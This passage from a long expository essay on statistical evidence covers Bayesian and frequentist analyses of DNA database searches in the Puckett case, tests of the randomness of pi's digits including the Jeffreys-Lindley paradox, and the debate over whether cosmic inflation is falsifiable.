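### Both calculations with three million possible sources

Suppose, for illustration, that three million people could have left the stain, including everyone in the database, and that all were equally likely to have done so before the DNA test. The search matched Puckett and excluded the 338,710 other people in the database, leaving 2,661,289 people untested. At a rate of 1 in 1.1 million, about 2.42 of them should share the profile by chance. The odds that Puckett left the stain are therefore 1 to 2.42, a probability of 29%.

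*The DNA database search controversy revisited* (Storvik and Egeland, 2006) gives the formulas for both sides of the dispute. With N possible sources, n people in the database and a random match probability of p, the odds against the matching man being the source are (N − n) × p to 1. The likelihood ratio for the source being somebody in the database is 1/(n × p). The table applies both methods to the Puckett figures and adds a third comparison, which Pawitan prefers.

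| Theory and rival | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puckett against anyone else | 1 to 2,999,999 | 1,240,000 | 1 to 2.42 |
| Someone in the database against someone outside it | 1 to 7.86 | 3.25 | 1 to 2.42 |
| Puckett against someone outside the database | 1 to 2,661,289 | 1,100,000 | 1 to 2.42 |

In the first row, the ratio is larger than 1.1 million because the rival theory includes people in the database, and the search ruled out 11.3% of its versions. In the second row, the ratio is small because a single match isn't very surprising even if the source is outside the database. But the prior odds are much higher, at 0.127, because the theory covers 338,711 people instead of one. After the search, Puckett is the only person in the database who could have left the stain, so "someone in the database did it" and "Puckett did it" become the same theory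 and must have the same odds.

Combining the ratio from one row with the prior odds from the other gives the wrong answer. If we combine the ratio of 3.25 with the prior odds for Puckett alone, we get odds of about 1 to 920,000, and the match looks worthless. If we combine the ratio of 1.1 million with the prior odds for the whole database, we get odds of 140,000 to 1 in favour of guilt. The statistician Philip Dawid made this objection to Stockmarr in 2001. The two theories become equivalent only after the search, so the ratio for one can't be used to judge the other.

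*Forensic identification* (2012) calls these the individual-focused and database-focused questions. The court needs an answer to the first, and either calculation provides it if the prior odds and the ratio belong to the same theory. Listing the theories in advance, as Pawitan does, also answers Stockmarr's worry that the theory came after the data. There is one theory for each person in the database and one for "nobody here". The search refutes all but two of them, and the ratio between those two is 1.1 million.

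Pawitan also objects to the ratio that Donnelly and Friedman (1999), in *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*, calculate for the matching person. They too hold that a search slightly strengthens a match. Pawitan's example is a database of people who were all newborn babies at the time of the crime. Any match must be a coincidence, yet the ratio is still 1.1 million. The prior odds that a baby committed the crime are zero, though, and multiplying them by 1.1 million still gives zero. The example is a good reason not to give a jury the ratio without discussing the prior odds.

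### The three million matter more than the search

A probability of 29% is far too low to convict anyone, but it depends heavily on the assumption of three million equally likely sources. An eyewitness had described the attacker as a white man. Ayres excludes women, people who aren't white, and anyone who was not yet an adult in 1972, and estimates that about 35,325 people in the database remain. This lowers the expected number of chance matches from 0.31 to 0.032.

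The same description also rules out people outside the database. Suppose it leaves 300,000 possible sources in all, including those 35,325. For the hypothesis that someone in the database left the stain, this narrowing raises the ratio from 3.25 to 31 and hardly changes the prior odds. For the hypothesis that Puckett left it, the narrowing raises the prior odds tenfold and hardly changes the ratio. Both calculations again give the same answer, odds of 4.2 to 1 that Puckett left the stain.

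Other facts that point to Puckett raise the odds of his guilt further. He was living in San Francisco in 1972 and had convictions for similar crimes. If these facts made him twenty times as likely to be the murderer as each of the untested men, the odds would be 83 to 1. There was also an earlier suspect, Robert Baker. If there had been an even chance before the DNA test that Baker was the murderer, and nobody had compared his DNA, the odds of Puckett's guilt would be only about half as high. Ayres concludes that the evidence, presented correctly, still strongly favours Puckett's guilt, but that the jury didn't have enough information to judge it.

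Donnelly and Friedman explain why cases that begin with a search still deserve more caution. When the police already have a suspect, the DNA test adds to other evidence against him, but when the search provides the suspect, there may be no other evidence. The match may also influence a witness who is later asked to identify him. These problems weaken the rest of the case but don't reduce the likelihood ratio of the match.

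### What the correction is good for

The committee's multiplication is useful for estimating how often a search will point to the wrong person. Storvik and Egeland calculate this as a frequentist error rate. With the Puckett figures and three million possible sources, about 83 of a thousand similar searches would match only the right person, and 201 would match only one wrong person. The other 716 would match nobody or more than one person.

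The error rate is therefore about 20% across all searches, but 71% across the searches that lead to a single suspect. The 71% is also the Bayesian probability that Puckett didn't leave the stain. Storvik and Egeland use the two rates only to explain the dispute and don't propose either for court, but they find the second more natural, because a search that finds nobody doesn't lead to a trial. Their frequentist calculation and the Bayesian one need the same assumption about how likely each person was to be the source.

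So the correction doesn't necessarily protect the defendant. A juror who took "one in three" to be the probability of innocence would think Puckett was probably guilty, but the calculation with three million equally likely sources makes him more likely innocent. If the other evidence is strong, the same reading makes him look much less likely to be guilty than he is.

The number of comparisons also depends on the kind of search. Arizona officials once compared the profiles of 65,000 people with one another and found 122 pairs who matched at nine of 13 loci. This many matches can occur even when random match probabilities are one in many millions or billions, because 65,000 people make 2.1 billion pairs, and there are 715 ways to choose nine loci from 13. Searching the same profiles for a match to one stain takes only 65,000 comparisons, so the Arizona result doesn't directly give the chance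 of a false match in such a search.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) argues that Stockmarr and Balding are each right in their own setting. If the expected number of chance matches in the population is far below one, as with full DNA profiles, a match is strong evidence even after a search. If it is far above one, as when an agency searches a whole population for people with a suspicious combination of traits, most matches are false. This is a good description of when to worry, but the paper uses the same formula, prior odds times likelihood ratio, in both settings, and only the numbers differ. Puckett's case falls in between, with about 2.7 chance matches expected among three million people.

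### Fresh digits and fresh loci

A search through pi works the same way. Suppose a machine prints nine digits, and a search of pi's first billion places, all equally likely starting points, finds them at exactly one. As with the row 123456789, the match only offsets the one-in-a-billion prior probability of that place, so someone who began with odds of 1 to 100 for pi against random digits still has those odds.

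Now the machine prints six more digits, and they are the next six from the same place. Nobody chose the place to fit these digits, so they multiply the odds by the full million, to 10,000 to 1.

The 1992 committee's proposal to test fresh loci relies on the same principle. In Donnelly and Friedman's example, one person in a database of 100,000 matches a profile with a random match probability of 1 in 10 million, and then also matches at fresh loci, where the probability is 1 in a million. The combined probability is 1 in 10 trillion. Under the 1992 rule, the jury would hear "one in a million". If the 1996 correction were applied to the combined figure, the jury would hear "one in 100 million".

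To see what the 1992 rule leaves out, suppose there are 300 million possible sources. After the search, about 30 untested people should share the first profile, so the odds for the suspect are 1 to 30. The fresh loci multiply these odds by a million, to about 33,000 to 1. A juror who heard only about the fresh loci, and started from 300 million possible sources, would arrive at odds of 1 to 300. The jurors also need to hear about the first match, because it had already raised the suspect's odds to 1 to 30 before the second test.

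Fresh data are not always available. In Puckett's case, the analyst could read only five and a half loci, and the search used all of them. Balding and Donnelly pointed out that under the 1992 rule some prosecutions would fail for this reason, despite strong DNA evidence.

### How courts and databases handle it now

In *People v. Nelson* (2008), the Supreme Court of California considered the case of a man whom a DNA database search had linked to a 1976 murder. The random match probability was one in 930 sextillion, and the court let the jury hear it without a correction for the search. The correction hardly matters when the probability is this small. Even multiplied by the eight billion people now alive, it is about 1 in 116 trillion, and any remaining doubt concerns relatives, laboratory mistakes or how the DNA got there.

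In 2012, Biedermann and colleagues described the view that a search strengthens the case as the prevalent one among forensic statisticians and the best supported, though they noted that some professional bodies still recommended otherwise. Database managers still use the multiplication at an earlier stage, when they decide which matches to report to the police.

The American national database now accepts profiles with as few as eight loci if the random match probability is at most 1 in 10 million. Puckett's stain would fail both conditions. Pawitan counted over 18 million profiles from convicted or arrested people in the database in 2021, so searching it for a stain that only just qualifies should produce about two chance matches.

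*A Fast-Fourier-Transform-Based Dynamic Likelihood Ratio Framework for Controlling False Positives*, by Laurent of INTERPOL, Burgers and colleagues (2026), proposes a threshold that depends on the size of the database. The database manager decides how many false matches are acceptable, and the program works out how large a likelihood ratio a match needs. For a 95% chance of no false match, the false-match rate for each comparison can be at most about 1 in 2 million when searching 100,000 profiles, and about 1 in 390 million when searching 20 million. The threshold also depends on which loci the stain's profile includes, so a match at a few loci with rare results can qualify even if a fixed minimum number of loci would have ruled it out. *Advances and Challenges in Forensic Genetics*, an editorial from September 2026, notes that the method still needs testing on databases in actual use.

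Stricter thresholds also miss more true matches. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* (2026) describes a test on the Swiss national database, using 174,493 profiles and 40 samples that each mixed DNA from two to five people. When the researchers reported every likelihood ratio of at least 1,000, they found 90% of the true contributors and 52 false ones in more than 24 million comparisons. The wrong person can reach a ratio of 1,000 at most once in 1,000 comparisons on average, by the same argument that limits a gambler's winnings at fair odds, so the limit was an average of about 24,000 false matches. With a threshold of a million, the researchers found almost no false matches, but only 57% of the true contributors.

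## Are pi's digits equally frequent? An exact law against every other possibility

In the pi cases so far, random digits were the diffuse theory and pi was the exact one. When we ask how often each digit occurs in pi itself, the exact theory is the law that each of the ten digits makes up exactly a tenth of pi's decimals. The diffuse theory allows any other set of ten frequencies, including sets arbitrarily close to the law.

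Theories with slightly different digit frequencies are harder to tell apart than theories with different starting places in pi. One wrong digit eliminates a starting place, but one more 7 only slightly raises the credibility of a theory in which 7s are a little too common. Nobody has proved that pi's digits are equally frequent, which is part of the conjecture that pi is normal, so for now people can only test it by counting digits.

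### Averaging over every set of frequencies

Gronau and Wagenmakers (2016), in *Bayesian Evidence Accumulation in Experimental Mathematics*, tested the law that all ten digits are equally frequent on the first 100 million decimals of pi, e, the square root of 2 and the natural logarithm of 2. The law gives any particular sequence of n digits a probability of 10<sup>-n</sup>. The rival theory allows any other set of frequencies, so to get a probability from it they had to spread prior weight over all the possible sets.

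They used a *Dirichlet prior*, a standard way of spreading probability over sets of proportions that add up to 1. One parameter controls how tightly the prior concentrates around equal frequencies. When it is 1, the prior is flat, meaning that every set of frequencies is equally credible, including one in which half of pi's decimals are 7s. Setting it to 50 gives the same prior as starting from the flat one and then seeing 490 digits, 49 of each kind. A digit's frequency typically differs from 10% by about 9 percentage points under the flat prior and 1.3 under the narrower one.

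With the flat prior, we can do the averaging one digit at a time. The rival's forecast for a digit is the number of times it has occurred so far plus 1, divided by the number of digits so far plus 10. For the row 141592, the forecasts are 1/10 for the first 1, 1/11 for the 4, 2/12 for the second 1, and then 1/13, 1/14 and 1/15. Their product is about 1 in 1.8 million. The law gives the row a probability of 1 in a million, so after six digits the data favor it by about 1.8 to 1.

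The first 100 million decimals of pi favor equal digit frequencies over the alternative of unequal ones by 1.86 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 1. The most common digit is 4, which occurs 10,003,863 times, and the least common is 5, with 9,993,478. Chance alone would typically move each count about 3,000 away from ten million. A frequentist test of the same counts gives a p-value of about 0.6, which doesn't reject equal frequencies but can't measure how strongly the counts support them.

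The Bayes factor depends heavily on the rival. The first two rows of the next table come from Gronau and Wagenmakers, and the other two apply the same method to rivals closer to the law.

| Typical distance of a digit's frequency from 10% under the rival | Bayes factor for equal frequencies |
|---|---|
| 9 percentage points (flat prior) | 1.86 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| 1.3 percentage points | 1.92 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
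| 0.01 percentage points | about 2,700 |
| 0.003 percentage points | about 4 |

The last rival differs from the law by about as much as chance would move the counts, so 100 million digits provide little evidence for one over the other. A factor of 10<sup>30</sup> therefore measures how badly a very vague rival predicted the digits, and does not apply to a rival in which 4 is more common than 5 by a few parts in a hundred thousand.

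Gronau and Wagenmakers expected complaints about the prior, so they used three. The first two were very different from each other, and the third, a mixture of an even and a lopsided prior, gave a factor of 1.41 × 10<sup>27</sup>. The other three numbers gave similar results, with factors between 7.6 × 10<sup>29</sup> and 7.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> under the flat prior. Gronau and Wagenmakers also pointed out that the choice of prior soon stops affecting the new evidence. Once there are enough digits, the factors under the flat and the narrower prior differ by a constant ratio of about 97 million, so each further digit changes both by the same proportion.

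All these calculations assume that each digit's frequency stays the same throughout. As with "pi, then sevens", only the prior counts against a theory in which the frequencies change beyond the digits examined.

### Slow evidence for the law, fast evidence against it

After n digits, the counts fix each frequency to within roughly 1/√n. Versions of the rival with frequencies further than that from the observed ones have predicted the digits badly, so the prior weight on them no longer helps. With a single free frequency, the useful share of the prior shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Ten frequencies that must add up to 1 leave nine free, so the useful share shrinks like (1/√n)<sup>9</sup>, or n<sup>-4.5</sup>. If the law is true, it lies inside the shrinking region and all its prior weight stays useful, so its lead grows like n<sup>4.5</sup>.

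Ten times as many digits therefore multiply the evidence by about 32,000, and each further factor of 32,000 requires ten times as many digits as the one before. For one trillion decimals of pi, the Bayes factor under the flat prior is about 4 × 10<sup>46</sup>, which is 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> times the factor for 100 million. The rule gives a ratio of 10<sup>18</sup>, but the counts at a trillion are slightly less even than at 100 million, relative to what chance would produce. When both theories are fully specified, such as pi from a stated place and random digits, each match multiplies the odds by ten, so 31 matching digits would give stronger evidence than these 100 million do.

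If the law is false, the evidence against it instead compounds as digits are added. Gronau and Wagenmakers simulated 1,000 rows of a million digits in which one digit had a probability of 11% and the other nine were equally likely. The evidence turned against the law in every row, and at the end the average Bayes factor against it was 1.19 × 10<sup>214</sup> under the flat prior. Each digit drawn this way multiplies the evidence against the law by about 1.00054 on average, which comes to a factor of ten for about every 4,300 digits.

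The next table gives approximate typical values under the flat prior.

| Digits read | If all digits are equally frequent | If one digit has frequency 11% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10<sup>12</sup> for the law | 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> for the law |
| 100,000 | 10<sup>16</sup> for the law | 10<sup>7</sup> against the law |
| 1,000,000 | 10<sup>21</sup> for the law | 10<sup>214</sup> against the law |
| 100,000,000 | 10<sup>30</sup> for the law | about 10<sup>23,400</sup> against the law |

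In the top right cell, the Bayes factor favors the law by billions to one even though the law is false. The digits do come from a version of the rival, but most of the rival's weight is on versions that predicted the digits much worse than the law did. Evidence for the rival accumulates with more digits, but the Bayes factor starts to favor it only after about 65,000. A frequentist test at the 0.05 level would correctly reject the law more than half the time at 10,000 digits.

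### The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

Frequentists and Bayesians can thus draw opposite conclusions from the same data. The British statistician Harold Jeffreys noticed this in the 1930s, and Lindley's *A Statistical Paradox* (1957) made it famous. Lindley showed that a result can be significant at the 5% level while the posterior probability of the rejected hypothesis is 95%.

Suppose a coin lands heads 13,360 times in 26,400 tosses. If the coin is fair, the probability of a result at least this far from half is 0.049, so a frequentist who uses the 0.05 level rejects fairness. A Bayesian who starts with even odds between a fair coin and one whose probability of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1 gets a Bayes factor of 18.6 in favor of fairness, and ends up 95% sure that the coin is fair.

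A parapsychology experiment produced a much bigger conflict. At the Princeton Engineering Anomalies Research laboratory, people tried to will an electronic random event generator to give high or low results. *On the Bayesian Analysis of REG Data* (Dobyns, 1992) gives the totals for eight years, in which the machine produced 104,490,000 binary events, each a hit or a miss depending on what the person had intended. Hits made up 50.0177% of the events, 18,471 more than half. Chance would give a result at least this far from half only about 3 times in 10,000.

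A uniform prior treats every hit rate from 0 to 100% as equally credible. Every possible number of hits then has the same probability, 1 in 104,490,001, or 9.6 × 10<sup>-9</sup>. If the machine is fair, the observed number has a probability of 1.14 × 10<sup>-7</sup>. The data therefore favor chance by the ratio of the two probabilities, 12 to 1.

The astronomer William Jefferys (not Harold Jeffreys) had raised the problem with these data. Jefferys (1990), in *Bayesian Analysis of Random Event Generator Data*, argued that p-values can grossly overstate the significance of such experiments, and that a small p-value may not be credible evidence of an anomalous phenomenon. Dobyns, who worked at the laboratory, wrote a reply.

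The factor of 12 combines two effects. One version of the rival, a hit rate of exactly 50.0177%, predicted the data about 685 times better than chance did. But a uniform prior puts only about 1/8,200 of its weight on hit rates near that value, and 685 divided by 8,200 is about 1/12. Physicists call this penalty the Ockham factor, according to *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013), after the medieval principle of not multiplying assumptions. It comes from dividing the measurement's uncertainty by the width of the prior. It resembles the penalty for a starting place in pi, except that it grows as data accumulate, since more events narrow the range of hit rates that still fit.

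A p-value contains no such penalty, so the same p-value means different things at different sample sizes. Suppose the p-value is 0.0003 and the prior is uniform. With 10,000 events, about 51.8% of them hits, the data favor the rival by about 9 to 1. With 740,000 events and about 50.2% hits, they favor neither theory. With ten billion events and about 50.002% hits, they favor chance by 116 to 1, because almost every share of hits that the rival allows fits the data poorly.

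The paradox also appeared with the four irrational numbers. Between 82,100 and 254,000 decimals of e, the digit counts are at times uneven enough for a test at the 0.05 level to reject the law. A result exactly at that level after 82,100 digits still favors the law by about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> over the flat rival, and by about 2 million over the narrower one. The test also rejected the law at several points for the square root of 2 and the logarithm of 2. Gronau and Wagenmakers acknowledge that a frequentist would object to repeated testing without a correction. They answer that someone else might have decided in advance to stop at such a point, and that nobody has defined the correction for a count of digits that grows forever.

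### How wide should the rival be?

The obvious objection is that the answer depends on the chosen width. Few people who thought minds can influence a machine would have expected 80% hits. Dobyns remarks that if such effects were large, nobody would be disputing them. The next table gives the Bayes factor for the Princeton data when the rival theory's prior probability is spread evenly over various ranges.

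| Hit rate under the rival | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 12 for chance |
| 45% to 55% | 1.2 for chance |
| 49% to 51% | 4 against chance |
| 49.9% to 50.1% | 42 against chance |
| 49.976% to 50.024% | 158 against chance |
| 49.999% to 50.001% | 1.1 against chance |
| Exactly 50.0177% | 685 against chance |

The data favor chance only if the range of hit rates extends more than about 4 percentage points either side of 50%. Dobyns found that the best range that includes only hit rates above 50% runs from 50% to 50.024% and gives 316 to 1 against chance.

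Dobyns also quotes an objection by the statistician Glenn Shafer, who thought that Bayesians shouldn't use their ordinary test where the paradox occurs. People choose a very wide prior because they know very little, but in this calculation, the less they know, the more strongly their prior counts against whatever narrow range of values the data support.

Shafer's complaint is a good argument against using a uniform prior automatically, but a weaker one against Bayesian testing. The width of the prior is part of the rival theory, and a theory that allows any hit rate did predict these data worse than the chance hypothesis. Someone with a better theory can state a narrower range before she sees the total, and the table shows how much she would gain by doing so.

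Bayesians have also shown that no sensible choice of width makes the tested hypothesis as improbable as the p-value might suggest. Berger and Sellke (1987) considered every prior that gives the two hypotheses equal weight, is symmetric about the tested value and never puts more weight on values further from it. For data with a p-value of 0.05, the tested hypothesis keeps a probability of at least 30% under all of them. For the Princeton data, the prior of this kind least favourable to chance is the range with a factor of 158, which gives chance a probability of 0.6%, about twenty times the p-value.

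The frequentist philosopher of statistics Aris Spanos has argued that Bayesians fail to allow for the large sample and that the paradox therefore counts against them. He recommends a smaller significance level for large samples, such as 0.003. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) argues that this only shows how arbitrary the level is, but accepts that testing an exact hypothesis needs special caution with *improper priors*, whose total weight is infinite. Jeffreys had already reached a similar conclusion about large samples, showing that the limit for rejection can't stay at a fixed number of standard errors as the sample grows (*50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses*, 2022). For the Princeton data and a uniform prior, the limit is 4.2 standard errors, or about 21,700 extra hits, compared with about 10,000 at the 0.05 level.

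Dobyns defended the frequentist test by comparing how often each method would be wrong. Suppose the true hit rate is either exactly 50% or 50.02%, and there are 150 million events. A frequentist who rejects chance at the 0.01 level is wrong 1% of the time in either case. A Bayesian with a uniform prior, who chooses whichever theory the Bayes factor favors, wrongly rejects chance only about twice in 100,000 tests but misses the real effect 27% of the time.

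The comparison shows that a uniform prior is bad for detecting tiny effects, but not that p-values are better than a Bayesian test with a narrower prior. Dobyns recognized that such a test would beat both p-values and the uniform prior if the only possibilities were 50% and 50.02%, but replied that the laboratory didn't know in advance how big an effect to expect.

Two other proposals would remove the conflict. The first is to test whether the hit rate lies in a small interval around half, rather than at exactly half. This often makes sense for machines, which are never perfectly fair, and it lets a Bayesian use a single prior for all possible hit rates. It suits pi less well, because mathematicians' hypothesis is that each digit has a frequency of exactly one tenth. The second is to find priors for which the sample size drops out of the Bayes factor, as *Objective Bayesian approach to the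 Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) does.

*Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) argues that there is no real conflict, because the p-value can't stay fixed forever if the tested theory is false. Suppose the Princeton hit rate was 50.0177%. Four times as many events would double the distance from chance to 7.2 standard errors, and even with the uniform prior the data would then favor the rival by about 14 million to 1. If the machine is fair, a p-value of 0.0003 is one of the rare false alarms that the frequentist has agreed to accept, and it will usually disappear with more events. The argument is right about the long run, but it doesn't help someone who has only the 104 million events and has to decide now.

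Jahn et al. (2000) reported a later replication in which the steady shift toward people's intentions, found in the earlier studies, gave way to a "polyglot pattern of structural distortions." The hypothesis of a 50.0177% hit rate did not predict those distortions. Even before that replication, the prior odds mattered more than the width of the range of hit rates. Someone who thought the odds of such an influence were 1 to 10,000 would have moved to 1 to 240 with the range from 49.9% to 50.1%, and only to 1 to 15 with the one hit rate that fits the data best.

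### Ganz's 222 blocks

Equal frequencies are only one of the properties that random digits have. In 2014 Reinhard Ganz announced that the decimals of pi fail another test, and concluded that they are "not statistically random." He used the first ten trillion decimals, and the test has four steps:

1. Cut the decimals into groups of nine, and collect the groups into 222 blocks of five billion each.
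2. In each block, count the groups that contain at least five identical digits in a row, such as 157777704. Random digits would give about 2.3 million per block. Write 1 for a block with more than that and 0 for the others.
3. Treat the resulting row of 222 ones and zeros as coin tosses, and measure the lengths of its runs. The row 00100011 has runs of 2, 1, 3 and 2.
4. Compare each run with the next one, and with another run about half the row away. For fair coin tosses, these differences should be symmetric around zero.

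Ganz rejected randomness at the 0.001 level if his statistic was beyond about 3.49. The two sets of differences gave 3.93 and 3.50.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2016), in *Reproducibility in computational science*, repeated the analysis and got identical numbers. They then ran the test on the same decimals with nine other block counts between 213 and 258, and none led to a rejection. They concluded that the test isn't robust and that Ganz's evidence is unconvincing. Without a reason for choosing 222 blocks, they wrote, it was hard to rule out cherry-picking or, "more charitably, a lucky fluke."

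Ganz answered that Bailey and colleagues hadn't evaluated the distribution of their results, and that anyone who does finds the effect again. The published values lend this some support. If pi's digits behave like random ones, the statistics should scatter around zero. Of the twenty values that Bailey and colleagues obtained, eighteen are positive, and the average is about 1.7. With 236 blocks, the first statistic is 3.44, just under its limit of 3.45. Counting rejections at a strict threshold hides this pattern. But all twenty values come from the same ten trillion decimals, cut at slightly different places, and the two statistics use the same runs. The values are therefore far from twenty independent results, and it is hard to say how surprising their average is.

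The charge of cherry-picking the block count also seems too strong. Five billion groups per block is a round number, and 222 such blocks use 9.99 trillion of the ten trillion decimals. The other nine counts give blocks of between 4.3 and 5.2 billion groups, which are less natural choices. Even if all ten counts were tried with both statistics, random digits would have at most about a 2% chance of being rejected. The choice of groups of nine, runs of five and differences between run lengths allowed more freedom. As with patterns noticed after the fact, nobody can list all the tests that would have seemed equally natural.

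Ganz also had no rival theory. Nothing in mathematics gives a reason to expect blocks of 45 billion decimals of pi to alternate in this way. The Bayes factors for equal frequencies don't bear on the alternation, since the digits could be equally frequent and still be arranged oddly. *Does Pi Conspire?* (2024), a post on a blog about computational complexity, accepts the criticism but calls it unsettling that 222 remains a "pothole" for pi, and asks whether some natural application might one day run into a similar number.

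Digits that Ganz didn't use could settle much of this. The 314 trillion known decimals contain thirty more stretches of ten trillion, and someone could run his test unchanged, with 222 blocks, on each. If his result was a fluke, the thirty stretches should give values scattered around zero, and a rejection at the 0.001 level would be unlikely in any of them.

### Running totals that stay on one side

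Roba and Podnieks (2025), in *Digits of pi*, also concluded that the digits aren't random, by a simpler method. For each of twelve constants, they kept a running total of the digits. After every digit, they recorded how many standard deviations the total was from its expected value, 4.5 times the number of digits so far. They did this for the first billion digits of each constant and the first ten billion of pi.

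Roba and Podnieks thought the gaps between observed and expected values would form a bell curve centred on zero, but the distribution was lopsided for seven of the twelve constants. For pi, most of the gaps lay between 0 and 1.6 standard deviations above the expected value. They also divided the gaps by a slowly growing factor, after which the results for random digits should eventually range all the way between −1 and +1. From 1.9 billion to ten billion digits, pi's results stayed between 0.24 and 0.60. They inferred that the first ten billion digits of pi aren't truly random, and doubted that computing many more would be worthwhile.

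The inference doesn't work, because the expected bell curve describes many separate rows of random digits, each measured once. When a single row is measured after every digit, each total is almost the same as the one before, so billions of measurements contain only a handful of independent ones. A total that has drifted above its expected value tends to stay there for a long time. If the digits are random, the running total has a 29% probability of staying on one side of its expected value from 1.9 billion digits to ten billion. Staying within the narrower band from 0.24 to 0.60 is less likely, but Roba and Podnieks read that band off the curve of the running total. Full swings between −1 and +1 take so long that ten billion digits are far too few to expect them.

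In 2016, Peter Trueb counted the digits in 22.4 trillion decimals of pi. The ten frequencies were between 1.5 standard deviations below a tenth and 1.9 above it, and their variance was about 25% higher than random digits would give on average. Roba and Podnieks also reasonably ask whether this should count as confirming the law. A 25% excess is ordinary, because with only nine free frequencies the variance typically differs from its average by about 47%. Counts this even after so many digits are again overwhelming evidence for the law over a flat rival.

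## Cosmic inflation: a scientific theory with endless versions

In the pi cases, anyone can list the versions of a theory, whether they are starting places or sets of digit frequencies. Physicists have no such list for cosmic inflation, the leading theory of the very early universe, and they keep inventing new versions. Critics say that no observation could count against inflation, because it has a version to fit nearly any result.

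The physicist Alan Guth introduced inflation in 1981. Scientific American's *Paul Steinhardt Disowns Inflation, the Theory He Helped Create* describes it as a burst of hyperaccelerated expansion in the first instants after the big bang. This would explain why the universe looks much the same in every direction. It would also have stretched tiny quantum fluctuations to astronomical size, seeding galaxies.

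Most models attribute the expansion to a field that filled space, the *inflaton*. A curve called the *potential* gives the energy for each value of the field, and the field moved along it like a ball rolling slowly down a shallow slope. Nobody knows the shape of the curve. Each proposed shape makes a new model, and most models have adjustable numbers, such as the width of the slope. A model also has to allow for an unknown period afterwards, called *reheating*, when the field's energy turned into hot matter.

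Models of inflation predict different values for two quantities. The *tilt* describes how the strength of the early density fluctuations depends on their size. It is exactly 1 if they were equally strong at every size, and slightly below 1 if the larger ones were a little stronger. The other, r, is the strength of the gravitational waves that inflation produced, relative to the density fluctuations. Cosmologists estimate both from the cosmic microwave background.

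One of the oldest models, named after Alexei Starobinsky, shows how specific a single version can be. Let N be the number of times the universe grew by a factor of e (about 2.72) between the time when the fluctuations we now observe took shape and the end of inflation. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Cosmological constraints on single-field inflation models from ACT/SPT data*, give the approximate predictions:

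tilt = 1 − 2/(N+3) − 3/(N+3)<sup>2</sup>

r = 12/(N+3)<sup>2</sup>

For N between 50 and 60, the tilt is between 0.961 and 0.967, and r is between 0.003 and 0.004. Other models predict values of r dozens of times larger, or far too small to measure.

### The BICEP2 announcement

In March 2014 the team behind BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced that it had found the kind of swirls in the polarization of the microwave background that gravitational waves from inflation would make. The swirls implied that r was about 0.2, though the Planck satellite team had reported an upper limit of 0.11 a year earlier. Scientific American's *Multiverse Controversy Heats Up over Gravitational Waves* reported that some physicists took the result as support both for inflation and for the idea that our universe is one of many.

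The discovery came into doubt in September, when the Planck team announced that dust in the Milky Way could account for the whole signal, according to Nautilus' *What If the Universe Didn't Start With the Big Bang?* (2014).

Paul Steinhardt helped to develop inflation in the 1980s and later turned against it. In the *Nature* article *Big Bang blunder bursts the multiverse bubble*, Steinhardt (2014) argued that the episode had exposed gaping holes in the theory. In slides for a talk that year, posted on SciVideos, he wrote that the outcome of inflation depends on the initial conditions, the adjustable numbers and where in the multiverse one looks, which makes the theory "so flexible that no test or combination of tests can disprove it." The slides also quote Andrei Linde, another of inflation's founders, who said in June 2014 that finding no gravitational waves wouldn't mean inflation was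 wrong. According to *About That Smoking Gun…*, Steinhardt complained that Linde had earlier called such waves a "smoking gun".

Linde's two statements are compatible. Suppose half of inflation's prior weight is on versions with waves strong enough to detect, and a rival theory rules out such waves. Detecting them would refute the rival, while failing to detect them would only halve the odds of inflation relative to the rival. But if a detection would raise a theory's odds, a failure to detect must lower them, at least slightly, so Steinhardt's complaint is fair against anyone who treated both results as support.

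### Nemenman's reply

In *A mathematical framework for falsifiability*, the physicist Ilya Nemenman (2015) answered that scientists don't need a separate rule against theories that can fit any result, because probability already penalizes them. His argument starts from the fact that a theory's probabilities for all possible results must add up to 1. If an experiment has 100 distinguishable results, a theory equally compatible with all of them gives each a probability of 1/100. A theory that allows only ten of them, equally, gives each of those 1/10. Whenever one of the ten occurs, the odds shift tenfold toward the second theory, just as each matching digit shifted them toward pi from a stated place.

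Over many experiments, a theory whose risky predictions fit the data will beat one that makes no risky predictions, unless the prior odds against the first theory were astronomical. Nemenman's example is the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's remark that evolution can't produce fossil rabbits in the Precambrian, the era before complex animals. Creationism is compatible with such rabbits and with their absence, so every fossil found where evolution predicts makes creationism less probable relative to evolution. This comparison doesn't require declaring creationism unscientific first.

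Nemenman admits that this method could reject a true but unfalsifiable theory. He also thinks Steinhardt's charge is too strong, since inflation is compatible with many kinds of universe but not all of them. He hopes physicists can settle the argument by calculating the likelihoods.

That calculation needs probabilities that inflation doesn't supply. Unlike the random-digits theory, a theory that merely permits every result doesn't assign a probability to any of them. Nemenman divides the probability equally. A defender of the theory could instead put most of it on results like the ones observed, and the penalty for flexibility would then be almost zero. His argument shows that there is such a penalty, but its size depends on the weights that somebody gives to the theory's versions.

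### Is the price high enough?

Gubitosi, Lagos and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian evidence and predictivity of the inflationary paradigm*, think the penalty for diffuse theories is too small. They apply Bayes's theorem at three levels: to the adjustable numbers within a model, to the models within a family, and to whole families, which they call paradigms. The average likelihood at one level serves as the likelihood at the next. They accept this procedure for numbers and models but want to change it for paradigms.

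They illustrate the problem with two theories of a quantity that can be measured with a standard error of 0.02. The sharp theory predicts exactly 0.5, and the vague one allows anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. If the measured value is 0.5, the data favor the sharp theory by about 20 to 1. If it is 0.4, five standard errors away, they favor the vague theory by about 13,000 to 1. Spreading a theory's probability twice as widely only halves its score, whereas the score falls exponentially as the prediction gets further from the measured value.

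Gubitosi and colleagues therefore ask how well a theory would have done if the data had been different. Their measure, *predictivity*, is the share of possible results that would have given the theory a poor score. It is near 1 for a theory that takes big risks and near 0 for one that would have done well whatever happened. They then multiply the theory's prior weight by

e<sup>−((1−P)/P)²</sup>

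where P is the predictivity. This factor is 1 when P is 1, and it falls toward zero as P does.

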